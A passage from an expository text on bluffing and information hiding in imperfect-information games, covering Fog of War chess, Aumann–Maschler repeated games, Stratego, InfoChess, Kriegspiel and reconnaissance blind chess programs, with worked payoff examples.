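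The model also leaves out what happens after Black decides whether to take the bishop. If Black leaves it on d6, Black can still take it next turn. White may retreat the bishop, or may move the queen to d1 so that the bishop really is protected, whereas a poker player cannot improve a bad card. Black may send a piece to find out where the queen is. An attack on the king can also outweigh any number of pawns. The two-thirds limit is therefore only a rough guide to real positions. A single capture also cannot show how often Obscuro makes this move with the queen behind the bishop and how often without it.

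### An ambush on the second move

White can profit from Black's ignorance almost as soon as the game begins. Suppose the game opens 1. c4 d5, with White moving the c-pawn two squares and Black moving the d-pawn two squares. These moves open the diagonals from White's queen to a4 and from a4 to Black's king on e8. If White now plays Qa4, the queen threatens to take the king next turn, and Black gets no warning.

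White's pawn on c4 also threatens to capture Black's pawn on d5. Zhang and Sandholm find that no black move deals with both threats. Pushing the pawn to d4 takes it out of danger but leaves the king exposed. Moving a bishop to d7 shields the king but blocks the black queen from protecting the pawn.

Moving the c-pawn to c6 looks better, since it blocks the diagonal and protects d5, but White then captures on d5 and Black does not know how to recapture, because it cannot see whether White has a queen on a4 or a knight on c3. If the queen is on a4, recapturing with the c-pawn reopens the diagonal and loses the king. If the knight is on c3 instead, recapturing with the queen loses the queen.

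White can win almost a full pawn on average by playing Nc3 most of the time and Qa4 occasionally. Obscuro also mixes in two quieter moves, Nf3 and e3, to discourage Black from pushing the pawn to d4. Zelfmat, who usually answers White's first move with 1...d5, told SavageOppress that he has often faced Nc3 and has to give up a pawn.

A rough calculation, again not from the paper, shows why a rare threat is enough. Suppose that winning the king is worth 20 pawns, and that Black can protect either the king or the pawn:

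| | Black protects the king | Black saves the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| White plays Qa4 | 0 | +20 |
| White plays Nc3 | +1 | 0 |

If White plays Qa4 one time in 21, Black loses an average of 20/21 of a pawn with either reply. The king is so valuable that a roughly 5% chance of an attack on it forces Black to protect it nearly every time, which lets White take the pawn. Playing Qa4 every time would be much worse for White, because Black would always protect the king and White would gain nothing.

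Leading humans play Qa4 more freely. One of them, for_fog_of_war, told SavageOppress that he usually opens with c4 followed by Qa4 and expected a strong engine to favour something similar. Obscuro opens with c4 in a sizeable minority of its games, but it gives Qa4 only a small probability after 1...d5. Qa4 has another benefit, which the calculation ignores. A queen on a4 can see up to 18 squares, by SavageOppress's count. SavageOppress also warns that a black pawn on b5 could capture the queen, although a player with a pawn on c4 would see a pawn on b5 before playing Qa4.

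Qa4 is a gamble that Black won't see the queen, rather than a bluff, because the threat is real. If Black could see the queen, Black would protect the king, and White would have wasted some time at most. Nc3 is closer to a bluff, since it wins a pawn partly because Black is guarding against a queen that has not moved, but it would not lose if Black could see it either. Unlike the bishop capture, neither move shows Black anything to interpret, so Black has to respond to what White might have done.

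### Losing in two moves

Black can also gamble in this opening, by saving the pawn and hoping that the queen is not on a4. By the rough calculation, Black should do this one time in 21. Both players then gamble in about one in 441 games that begin this way, and Black loses those games immediately.

This happened in one of Obscuro's games against itself, when Black answered Qa4 by pushing the pawn to d4 and White took the king on the next move. Ten of the 10,000 games ended within six moves by each side, and in all ten a player had failed to guard against a queen on a4, or on a5 when Black was attacking. In one of them, the black queen was already attacking the white king from a5 when White moved its own queen to a4.

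Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games may be examples of optimal play, because "bluffs must sometimes get called". A perfect equilibrium player would occasionally lose this way even to an opponent moving at random, though Obscuro won all 1,000 of its test games against one. They take a similar view of longer games. Most of the 20 games against the top-ranked human were decided when one side lost material to something it could not see, which they attribute more to calculated risks than to poor play.

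Obscuro rarely takes the risk of 1...d5. Black opened with d5 in only 0.9% of the 10,000 games, and with a knight or pawn move to c6, which closes the diagonal, in 57.6%. White scored 57.5% overall, compared with about 55% in ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm believe the weak diagonal accounts for White's larger advantage, because it prevents Black from developing naturally.

### A queen's march from a losing position

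In one of its games against the top-ranked human, Obscuro was playing White and losing, down a bishop or knight. It moved its queen around the edge of the board, from g8 to g1, then to a1, a7 and a8, which left its own king with no defenders. In its last four moves, Black moved a queen once and a knight three times. On the last move, the knight made a capture on b6, and White's queen then took the black king.

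If Black had known what the queen was doing, Black could easily have stopped the attack or gone after the white king instead. Obscuro's plan therefore relied entirely on the fog, but it was not a bluff. When White bluffs by capturing on d6 with an unprotected bishop, Black sees the capture and has to decide whether the queen is behind the bishop. Here White wanted Black to see nothing, rather than to mistake a weak move for a strong one.

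The queen's route was still somewhat cautious. Obscuro could have moved the queen to a8 one move earlier and won anyway. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that it moved the queen to a7 first because the black king might have been on b8, where it could have captured a queen on a8.

Leaving the king undefended would usually be reckless, but a player who is already losing risks less by doing it. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and White expects −0.8 from playing on normally. A gamble that wins with probability s and otherwise loses is worth 2s − 1, so it is better than normal play if it works more than one time in ten. In an even position, it would have to work more than half the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and one success against one opponent does not show how often the real attack would have worked.

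Such gambles can fail. In reconnaissance blind chess, players inspect a small area of the board before each move. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* includes a game in which the program Penumbra moved its queen to h2, deep in its opponent's territory, where the opponent found and captured it.

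## Hiding and revealing information over the course of a game

In a game with many moves, an opponent can learn something from each one. A player with a secret therefore has to decide how much of it to use, and when, because the moves that make the best use of it often give it away. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that were published as a book in 1995. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces the whole field back to these reports.

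### One secret and many rounds

Chance picks one of two states, A or B. Ann learns which it is, and Bob knows only that the probability of A is p. They then play the same small game repeatedly, moving at the same time, with payoffs that depend on the state. Each sees the other's past moves, but Bob does not see the payoffs, because he could quickly work out the state from them (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008, *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*). Bob pays Ann, so she tries to maximize the long-run average payoff while he tries to minimize it.

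*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) gives Aumann and Maschler's reasons for using the long-run average payoff. Players may not know how long a game will last, or may find its length too much trouble to plan around. A strategy that does well on this measure is also close to optimal in any game that is long enough.

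If Ann ignores her secret and plays the same way in both states, Bob learns nothing from her moves. They are then in effect playing the average of the two games, with weight p on A and 1 − p on B. The value of this average game, u(p), is what Ann can guarantee without using her information. The theory describes how much more she can get by using some of it.

### When Ann should reveal nothing

In the first example, from Aumann and Maschler, Bob pays Ann these amounts:

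| | State A, Bob plays Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play only once, Ann should use what she knows and choose Top in state A and Bottom in state B. If the two states are equally likely, Bob picks the wrong column half the time, so she averages 1/2. But if they play repeatedly, her first move reveals the state to Bob. In every later round he plays Right in state A or Left in state B, and she gets nothing.

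If Ann ignores her secret and plays Top with probability x, she averages px when Bob plays Left and (1 − p)(1 − x) when he plays Right. These are equal when x = 1 − p, which gives u(p) = p(1 − p), or 1/4 at even odds. She can earn that in every round, however long the game lasts, and she cannot do better in the long run.

If Bob also knew the state, Ann would earn nothing, so her information advantage is 1/4 a round, although she never acts on what she knows. She would earn just as much if neither player knew the state, because her profit comes entirely from Bob's ignorance. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the dilemma of the informed player, who "cannot use the information on the state without revealing information".

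Ann can do a little better if she knows when the game will end. In a game of ten rounds, she can hide her secret for nine, earning 1/4 each time, and use it in the last, when Bob has no chance to respond. That gives her an average of 0.275. If she used it in the first round, she would average 0.05. Renault proves that the informed player's average never rises as a game gets longer. In this example, Ann's average is at most 1/√T above 1/4 in a game of T rounds, so over 10,000 rounds she gains at most 0.01 per round.

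### When Ann should reveal everything

Changing each 1 to −1 reverses the advice:

| | State A, Bob plays Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Now u(p) = −p(1 − p), so at even odds Ann loses 1/4 per round if she ignores what she knows about the state. If she plays Bottom in state A and Top in state B, she never loses. Bob soon learns the state, but he can't use it because he has no move that hurts her.

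### When Ann should reveal part

Gilpin and Sandholm credit the third example to Shmuel Zamir. Bob has three moves:

| | State A: Left | Middle | Right | State B: Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Ann reveals the state, Bob plays Middle in A and Left in B, and she gets 0. If she hides it completely and the two states are equally likely, Bob plays Right, where her possible gains and losses of 2 average out to 0.

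Ann can earn 1 a round by giving Bob a hint that is sometimes false. In state A, she picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In state B, she does the reverse. She then plays the row she picked for the rest of the game. If Bob sees Top, his probability for state A rises from 1/2 to

(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = **3/4**.

Given that belief, Top earns Ann an average of 3 against Left, 1 against Middle and 1 against Right, so Bob cannot hold her below 1. The same is true, with Left and Middle swapped, if he sees Bottom. After Top, Middle would hold her average to 0 only if Bob were sure the state was A, but he still gives B a probability of 1/4. Right would hold it to 0 or less only if her row were no more likely than not to suit the state, but it does so with probability 3/4.

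When Ann plays Bottom in state A, she is bluffing. If Bob knew the state was A, he would play Right and win 2 from her every round. Without knowing the state, he finds Right too risky, because Ann usually plays Bottom in state B, where he would lose 2 by playing Right.

### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is the "concavification" of u, written cav u, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two states, its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u.

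In the first example, u is an arch and the string lies along it, so Ann gains nothing by revealing information. In the second, u sags between two ends at 0, and the string runs straight across. In Zamir's example, u is shaped like an M, with a value of 0 when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, and peaks of 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4. The string is flat between the peaks, so at even odds the value is 1, and Ann's best plan is to move Bob's belief to one peak or the other. If p is below 1/4 or above 3/4, the string touches the graph and she should reveal nothing.

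Ann can always reach the string because she has a lot of control over Bob's beliefs. Her only constraint is that his belief after her move, averaged over the moves she might make, must equal his belief before it. In Zamir's example, his belief goes to 3/4 half the time and 1/4 half the time, which averages 1/2. The constraint also holds for Ann's pot-sized bets in poker. She bets three quarters of her hands, and when she does, Bob believes she has a 2/3 chance of being strong. She checks the rest, and then he knows she is weak. His average belief is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the chance she started with.

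She can give Bob any set of beliefs whose probability-weighted average is his initial belief p that the state is A. To give him the belief r with probability λ, she sends the matching signal with probability λr/p in state A and λ(1 − r)/(1 − p) in state B. She can then stop using her secret and earn u(r) a round.

Ann's average payoff also cannot be higher than the string at p. Bob's belief moves whenever her play depends on the state, but it stays between 0 and 1 and does not drift up or down on average, so it cannot keep moving by large amounts forever. Eventually it settles, and from then on Ann plays almost as if she had no secret. If Bob plays the best strategy for the average game at his current belief, she earns roughly u at the belief where he settles. Those final beliefs average p, so her average payoff is at most the height of the string there.

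This argument assumes that Bob knows Ann's strategy, which he needs to calculate his beliefs. He also has a strategy that works without this knowledge, which Gilpin and Sandholm explain using a theorem of David Blackwell's. Bob keeps two running averages of what Ann would have earned so far, one assuming the state is A and the other assuming it is B. When either average rises above its target, he mixes his moves to bring it back down. In the first example at even odds, both targets are 1/4, so Ann's average will end up no higher than 1/4 in either state, even if Bob never learns which one it is.

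In all these games, Ann uses her information only once, at the start. Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove that this also gives her the best guarantee under many other scoring rules for endless games, provided that no finite number of rounds affects the result. Revealing a secret bit by bit doesn't help, because Bob can wait until she has finished, and the rounds he loses in the meantime don't count. Under some of these rules, though, the game has no value. Bob can hold Ann to her guarantee if he knows her strategy, but no single strategy of his does so against all of hers.

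### Choosing the moment

The theory is harder to apply to Stratego and Fog of War chess because both players have secrets, the position changes and the game ends. Renault reports an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which both players have a secret and the endless game has no value. One player can guarantee no more than −1/4, while the other can't guarantee to keep the first player's payoff below 0. The game does have a value if it lasts a fixed number of rounds.

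Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, study games in which players move continuously and only one of them knows the objective. Because the position keeps changing, the informed player may need to influence the opponent's beliefs at several points, instead of only at the start. In one such game, Hexner's game, two players called Ann and Bob move around a plane, and Ann wants to finish closer than Bob to a target that only she knows. In equilibrium, she heads for the average of the possible targets, as if she did not know the right one, until a critical moment, and then goes for the real target. That moment depends on how the players can move and how heavily their movement is penalized. If it would fall before the start of the game, she heads for the real target from the beginning.

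Ghimire and colleagues also simulated an American football play with eleven players a side. The offence secretly chooses either a run up the middle or a throw by the quarterback. In the strategies they computed, the offence's movements looked the same for both plays during the first half second and revealed the choice only after that. They compare this with coaches' estimates that a real play becomes clear after about a second. The simulation has only two plays and greatly simplifies tackling, so the rough match is not strong evidence about real football.

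They also prove that the informed player never needs to mix more actions at any moment than there are possible secrets, even when infinitely many actions are available. Ann's two rows in Zamir's example, one for each state, fit this pattern. The proof assumes that the informed player can control exactly what the opponent will believe, so it does not cover games where chance affects what happens after a move.

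### What a hidden piece is worth in Stratego

Nobody can calculate u for Stratego, but programs that play it well still have to weigh information against pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash, trained by playing against itself, won 84% of its games against top human players on the online platform Gravon in 2022. Ataraxos, by Sokota and colleagues, has since surpassed it.

In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe a game that DeepNash, playing Blue, won after giving up a 7, an 8 and some other pieces early on. Every battle reveals both pieces, so DeepNash learned from these losses where Red's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were. The human playing Red still had every piece ranked 7 or higher and was well ahead in material. But DeepNash's key pieces were still hidden, and it valued its position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 for a loss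 to 1 for a win, which corresponds to a winning chance of about (1 + 0.403)/2, or 70%.

The rules may explain why this knowledge could be worth two strong pieces. Among pieces that move, only a 10 beats a 9. Once Blue knows where Red's 10 is, Blue's 9 can attack any other moving piece, and the worst outcome is an even trade with Red's 9. Red does not know which blue pieces are dangerous, so it risks losing an 8 whenever that piece attacks an unknown one.

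The 70% estimate comes from a neural network, which outputs a number without an explanation. Perolat and colleagues attribute the estimate to the hidden pieces, which is plausible because the material favoured Red. However, the network learned from games between copies of DeepNash, so its estimate may not be accurate against a human. One win is also weak evidence of whether the true figure was 70% or 50%.

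In another position, DeepNash did not take a 6 that its hidden 9 could have captured. Perolat and colleagues think it probably valued keeping the 9 secret more than winning the 6. The capture would have won one piece, but Red could then have kept weaker pieces away from the 9 and sent the 10 after it. Ann faces a similar choice in the first of Aumann and Maschler's examples, where using her secret helps her once and hurts her in every later round. Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, so a secret given up early could have been useful for a long time, but the same capture might be right near the end.

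### DeepNash's three bluffs

In one game, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout as if it were its 10, chasing a human opponent's piece that it knew was an 8. The Scout would have lost to the 8. DeepNash had already lost its only 9, so its 10 was the only piece it had left that could beat an 8. The human decided that the pursuer was probably the 10 and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy, which beats a 10 if it attacks first. The Scout captured the Spy instead, and after that none of the human's pieces could attack DeepNash's real 10 and survive.

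Red could have called this bluff by attacking with the 8, but that would have won only a Scout if DeepNash was bluffing and lost the 8 if it was not. Like Black, whose queen could capture the bishop on d6, Red had much more to lose than to gain, so DeepNash could bluff often. Attacking with the Spy seemed to let Red win a 10 without risking the 8, but it risked the Spy, which was also valuable. DeepNash also had to move the Scout one square at a time, because a longer move would have revealed that it was a Scout.

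DeepNash also moved its hidden 10 so that it looked like a lower piece. An opponent who believes this may attack it with an 8 or a 9 and lose the attacker. This is the "false impression of weakness" that von Neumann and Morgenstern described, and it resembles slow-playing a strong hand in poker. It is not a bluff in the sense used for the bishop capture, since an opponent who recognised the 10 would stay away from it. It does depend on bluffs, though, because if only real 10s behaved like 10s, opponents would have no reason to doubt a piece that behaved like one.

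In a third game, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout near the enemy 10, as a player might do with the Spy. This bluff can restrict the movements of the 10, the strongest piece on the board, as long as the opponent does not identify the Scout. Unlike the Scout that chased the 8, this one gained by passing for the Spy, the weakest piece that can move.

Perolat and colleagues note that "bluffing" is a human observer's description of these moves. Murphy (2026) raises a related difficulty in *InfoChess*. We readily call a move a bluff when it looks like something a human bluffer would do, but many of DeepNash's other moves probably combine winning material, learning about the enemy's pieces and hiding its own, in proportions that are hard to measure. Even the Scout's chase might have been worthwhile just for what Red's reply would reveal. The untaken 6 is even harder to interpret, because the only evidence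 is a move that DeepNash did not make.

### A game about nothing but information

Murphy's solution was InfoChess, a game without captures. Each side has a king, pawns, bishops and rooks on an ordinary chessboard, and each king starts on one of four squares chosen at random. Every piece moves one square in any direction and sees the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also see along the lines they move along in chess, and pawns block the opponent's view. On each turn, a player moves a piece other than the king, then moves the king, then assigns probabilities to the squares where the enemy king might be. The player scores the probability they gave to the correct square. After 25 turns each, the higher total wins.

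InfoChess has no captures, so an opponent cannot punish a player for leaving a piece unprotected. Because bluffing normally involves putting something at risk, the game isolates searching and hiding better than it isolates bluffing.

The scoring rule keeps the game simple for humans, who can name a single square instead of assigning probabilities to several. But it does not reward players for reporting their probabilities honestly. A player who thinks the king is on one square with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 can expect to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting those probabilities, and 0.6 by putting all the probability on the more likely square.

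Some of Murphy's programs use *information gain*, how much a move is expected to reduce uncertainty, to choose moves. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 4 bits if the opponent's king is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares. Suppose a move would reveal eight of those squares. Half the time, the player sees the king and has no uncertainty left about its position. Otherwise, eight possible squares remain, which is 3 bits. The expected uncertainty after the move is therefore 1.5 bits, so the information gain is 2.5 bits.

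Murphy compared five programs with fixed rules:

| Program | How it moves its other pieces | How it moves its king |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | At random |
| VisMax | To see as many new squares as possible | At random |
| BeliefMax | To gain the most information, using a learned model of where the king is likely to be | At random |
| HidingVisMax | Like VisMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see |
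| HidingBeliefMax | Like BeliefMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see |

A sixth program was trained by reinforcement learning. It played many games and came to favour moves that improved its score relative to its opponent's. It played 30% of these games against itself and the rest against the other five programs.

Each pair of programs played 200 matches. Using the learned model of the enemy king raised a program's score, and hiding its own king lowered its opponent's score. HidingBeliefMax, which did both, was the strongest of the five programs with fixed rules, and the reinforcement learner beat all five.

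However, the reinforcement learner's toughest opponent was BeliefMax, whose king wanders at random, not HidingBeliefMax. VisMax also did slightly better against the learner than HidingVisMax did. Murphy presumes that the learner found a way to exploit the hiding programs' more predictable kings. If a king always goes to the best hiding place, an opponent who can work out where that is can find the king more easily, just as an opponent can deduce the hidden moves of a Fog of War chess player with a fixed strategy.

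Murphy also tested how accurate the programs' beliefs about the king's location were. The entropy of a program's belief measures its uncertainty, and cross entropy measures how surprised the program would be, on average, to learn the king's true square. The two agree when the beliefs are accurate, and they mostly did, except in matches against the reinforcement learner. Players do not normally learn the king's true square, so another version of the measure uses only what they see after each move, which is either the king on some square or no king. This version also showed a mismatch against the reinforcement learner, late in the game.

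Murphy takes this to suggest that the learner moves its king in ways the belief model does not predict. That could be a learned form of misdirection. But the belief model was trained only on games between Random and VisMax, whose kings move at random, so some of the mismatch may arise because the learner moves its king with a purpose.

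## What a program assumes the opponent knows

Murphy's belief model estimates where the enemy king is. A bluff's value depends on the opponent's reply, so a program deciding whether to bluff also needs an assumption about what the opponent knows. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2019) describes two extreme assumptions. A player who assumes the opponent knows the exact position could never risk a surprise attack, while one who assumes the opponent knows nothing could take far too many risks.

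### Three assumptions about one capture

In the toy model of the bishop capture, White gains 1 pawn from a bluff if Black leaves the bishop alone and loses 2 if Black takes it. Suppose the queen protects the bishop a fifth of the time, and a program playing White is deciding whether to capture without protection.

A program that assumes Black sees the whole board expects Black to take the bishop, so it values the bluff at −2 and never makes it. It would also have rejected Obscuro's queen march around the edge of the board.

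Suppose the program assumes that Black picks at random from 30 legal moves, only one of which takes the bishop. The bluff then seems to earn 29/30 − 2/30 = 0.9 pawns, so the program bluffs every time. It would also take an obviously defended pawn with its queen, because it counts 1 for the pawn and subtracts only 9/30 for the risk to the queen, for an expected gain of 0.7 pawns.

To value the bluff correctly, the program must assume that Black knows how often White bluffs but not whether White is bluffing now. White then does best to bluff in half of the unprotected cases, as worked out earlier.

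Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, define these assumptions more exactly. A *paranoid* player assumes that the opponent knows which pure strategy the player will use, even if the player picks it at random. An *overconfident* player assumes that the opponent moves at random. The usual assumption in game theory lies in between, with an opponent who knows the player's probabilities but not the result of the draw. This is what Ann would expect to win in the coin game under each assumption:

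| What Ann assumes about Bob | Always left | Left 70% of the time | Left half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows which hand she chose | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| He knows only her probabilities | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| He guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row gives her a reason to mix evenly. In the other two rows, every strategy looks equally good, so she might as well always choose left.

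The paranoid assumption gives the same results as the usual one when nothing is hidden. Programs for ordinary chess have relied on it for decades, which makes it tempting to use in games with hidden information too.

### Solving sampled positions as open games

A common shortcut lets programmers reuse software written for games with no hidden information. The program randomly samples positions that fit what it has seen. It evaluates each legal move in each position with an ordinary search, as if both players could see everything, and plays the move with the best average score.

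In *Game-Tree Search with Combinatorially Large Belief States*, Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian applied this method to Kriegspiel, using GNU Chess to evaluate positions. They believed their program was the first to play the whole game reasonably well. Its best version won 65% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and drew nearly all the rest.

Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a study of bridge that appeared in a journal in 1998, identified two faults in the shortcut, which they called strategy fusion and non-locality. Both appear in the betting game between Ann and Bob. With a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, the tree below gives Ann's winnings:

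- Ann's hand is strong (half the time)
  - She checks: 1
  - She bets
    - Bob folds: 1
    - Bob calls: 2
- Ann's hand is weak (half the time)
  - She checks: 0
  - She bets
    - Bob folds: 1
    - Bob calls: −1

*Strategy fusion* means combining the best plans for different positions into one that a real player could not follow. Suppose a sampling program is playing Bob and estimates, before the deal, what the game is worth to him. With open cards, he would fold to a strong bet and call a weak one. Ann would therefore check her weak hands, and Bob would win the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5. But the real Bob sees the same bet whether Ann's hand is strong or weak, so he has to treat both cases alike. If Ann plays perfectly, the most he can average is 0.25. The program would therefore turn down an offer of 0.4 to leave the table, which Bob should accept.

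*Non-locality* means that the right decision at one point in the game tree depends on what happens elsewhere in the tree. Suppose Ann has bet and the program must choose Bob's reply. It samples strong and weak hands for Ann equally often, because she is dealt them equally often. Calling wins 2 against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one, so the program calculates an average gain of 0.5 and always calls. But Ann's bet is evidence about her hand. If she bets all her strong hands and bluffs with half of her weak ones, only a third of her bets are weak, and calling gains nothing on average. If she never bluffs, Bob loses 1 every time he calls. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (Whitehouse, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which a program gives weight to a position that could have arisen only if the opponent had passed up an immediate win.

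The same tree shows why the method does not bluff. When the program plays Ann, it knows her cards, so if her hand is weak, it is weak in every position the program samples. In each of them Bob sees the hand and calls, so betting is worth −1 and checking is worth 0, and the program checks. With a strong hand, it expects Bob to fold to a bet, so it values betting and checking equally. It never finds that bluffing with weak hands would get Bob to call when she bets strong ones.

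The program also would not pay to hide information. Suppose Ann's card will be face up unless she pays 0.1 to keep it face down. Hiding it is worth 0.25 a round to her, so she should pay. But the program solves every position as if the card were face up, so it values the game at 0.5 either way. A program playing Bob would likewise not pay to peek at the card, because each sampled position already specifies the card.

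Taking more samples does not help. Ann's hand can only be strong or weak, and the program has already considered both.

These faults may not show when two sampling programs play each other. If Bob's program always calls, Ann's program is right never to bluff. As long as it bets its strong hands, it wins 2 half the time, for an average of 1, equal to the whole pot. A program that cannot bluff would therefore look excellent in such a match.

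Sampling has nevertheless worked well in bridge, where the deal hides the cards but everyone sees each play. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested it on a large set of bridge problems from an expert text. Sampling solved 66% of them, and a new method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95%. The paper also identified five errors in the text. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reduces strategy fusion by looking some moves ahead before treating the positions as open.

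But correcting the two faults is not enough to make a program bluff. *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* describes a class of games that Frank and Basin studied, in which the opponent has complete information. No known algorithm can quickly find the best pure strategy in every large game of this kind. Even a perfect solution would not include a bluff like Ann's, because an opponent who can see a weak hand will call.

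### Paranoia against overconfidence in Kriegspiel

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2006) tested which of the two extreme assumptions does less harm in *Overconfidence or Paranoia?*. Their program searches through information sets instead of separate positions, so it must choose the same move in all the positions it cannot tell apart. At the opponent's turn, the paranoid version assumes the worst outcome for itself, and the overconfident version takes an equally weighted average over all the opponent's moves.

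Suppose one move wins in 999 possible positions and loses in one, while another move always draws. The paranoid program chooses the draw, without considering whether the opponent could know enough to find the one refutation. In Kriegspiel, nearly every information set contains a lost position, so a thorough paranoid search would rate every move as a loss and choose at random. The program may even play better if it samples too few positions to include a lost one.

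The overconfident program often fails to defend itself, because it considers the opponent's best move no more likely than any other. This does less harm when the program knows very little. Suppose the opponent has ten moves, and each is best in a tenth of the positions the program considers possible. Even if the opponent always finds the best move, all ten are equally likely given what the program knows.

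The two versions played 500 games for each combination of search depths, with 30 seconds a move. A depth of one means looking one move ahead, counting each player's moves separately. This table gives the percentages of games that the overconfident version won and lost:

| | Overconfident, depth 1 | Overconfident, depth 2 | Overconfident, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid, depth 1 | 8–1 | 15–2 | 12–2 |
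| Paranoid, depth 2 | 22–4 | 19–5 | 16–17 |
| Paranoid, depth 3 | 24–4 | 31–4 | 16–14 |

The margin of error is up to 4 percentage points. The overconfident version was clearly ahead in seven of the nine pairings and about level in the other two. Most games were draws, partly because Parker and colleagues stopped any game after 160 moves, counting both sides.

Both versions were weak, though. Against an opponent moving at random, the overconfident version won only 48% of its games at depth one, 50% at depth two and 32% at depth three. The paranoid version won 5%, 29% and 22% at the same depths. When two random players met, each won about 6%, so the paranoid version at depth one won no more often than a random player.

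Searching deeper also left less time to sample positions. The overconfident version examined an average of 1,683 positions a move at depth one and 67 at depth three. An information set in Kriegspiel can contain more than 10<sup>13</sup> positions. The version's poorer results at depth three may have come from small samples, or from applying a bad model of the opponent more often.

Parker and colleagues considered the objection that their programs were too weak to make the excellent moves that paranoid play guards against. They replied that, if so, the paranoid version was losing to programs that played Kriegspiel badly. That is a fair criticism of the paranoid version, but it does not show that overconfidence would work against a strong opponent. A program that leaves its queen where the opponent could take it will often keep the queen if the opponent cannot find it or does not look for it.

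The experiment also provides little evidence about bluffing. Neither version assumed that the opponent draws conclusions from what it observes, so neither could work out how often to bluff. An overconfident program may make a move that looks like a bluff, but only because it underestimates the chance that the opponent will punish it.

In *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, a longer paper from 2010, Parker and colleagues reported that the overconfident version led in all nine Kriegspiel pairings. They also tested simpler ten-move games, which each program could search to the end, and varied how many of each player's moves were hidden, from none to all. Overconfidence generally did better. Paranoia came out ahead only in a simplified version of the African board game kalah, when few or no moves were hidden, and overconfidence's lead in that game tended to grow as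 more were hidden. The advantage of overconfidence is therefore not just a result of small samples in Kriegspiel.

The two versions were evenly matched when nothing was hidden and every game ended in a win or a loss, because a program that searches to the end always recognises a forced win, even if it assumes random replies. Every reply to a winning move leaves the program winning, so the move gets the maximum average score, while a move that allows even one good defence scores less.

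Neither assumption is always better. Parker and colleagues built two small games with hidden moves. In one, the paranoid player wins an average of 0.25 a game from the overconfident player, and in the other, the overconfident player wins the same amount.

### Surprise attacks in reconnaissance blind chess

In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a player looks at a three-by-three patch of the board before each move, and the opponent never finds out which patch it was. This makes it harder to work out what the opponent knows than in poker, where everyone knows which cards each player has seen. There are 36 patches, so after seven turns the opponent could have made any of 36<sup>7</sup>, or about 78 billion, sequences of choices.

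Markowitz and colleagues found that a program choosing its patches to reduce uncertainty had to consider an average of only 181 possible arrangements of the enemy pieces. When they also counted what the opponent might have seen, their estimate rose to about 10<sup>68</sup> possibilities.

Penumbra, which won the official 2020 competition against 33 other programs, keeps a sample of guesses about what the opponent knows. Each guess is a set of positions that the opponent might consider possible. When Penumbra simulates the rest of the game, the simulated opponent chooses moves based on one of these sets, not on the true position. Penumbra can therefore give some value to an attack that the opponent is unlikely to notice.

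One such attack came when Penumbra, playing White, moved its queen to g8, next to a black rook on h8 that could have taken it. After looking at the patch around d2, Black could have narrowed the queen's location only to 25 squares. Black did not find the queen, which took the king on the next turn. If Black had tried to move the rook to f8, the rook would have run into the queen and captured it by accident. A program that assumed its opponent could see the whole board would have rejected the queen's move to g8, as well as Penumbra's failed queen move to h2.

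Penumbra has two optional settings that make the simulated opponent more dangerous. *Caution* is the share of simulated games in which the opponent considers at most four positions possible. The true position is always among them, so the fewer there are, the more the opponent knows. *Paranoia* controls how much weight Penumbra gives to a move's worst result so far instead of its average.

For example, suppose a risky move has an average result of 0.5 and a worst result of −1, while a safer move has an average of 0.2 and a worst of 0. With no paranoia, the risky move is better. With paranoia at 30%, it scores 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, and the safer move scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so Penumbra would prefer the safer one. (These values are invented, and the calculation leaves out a bonus for moves that Penumbra has not explored much.)

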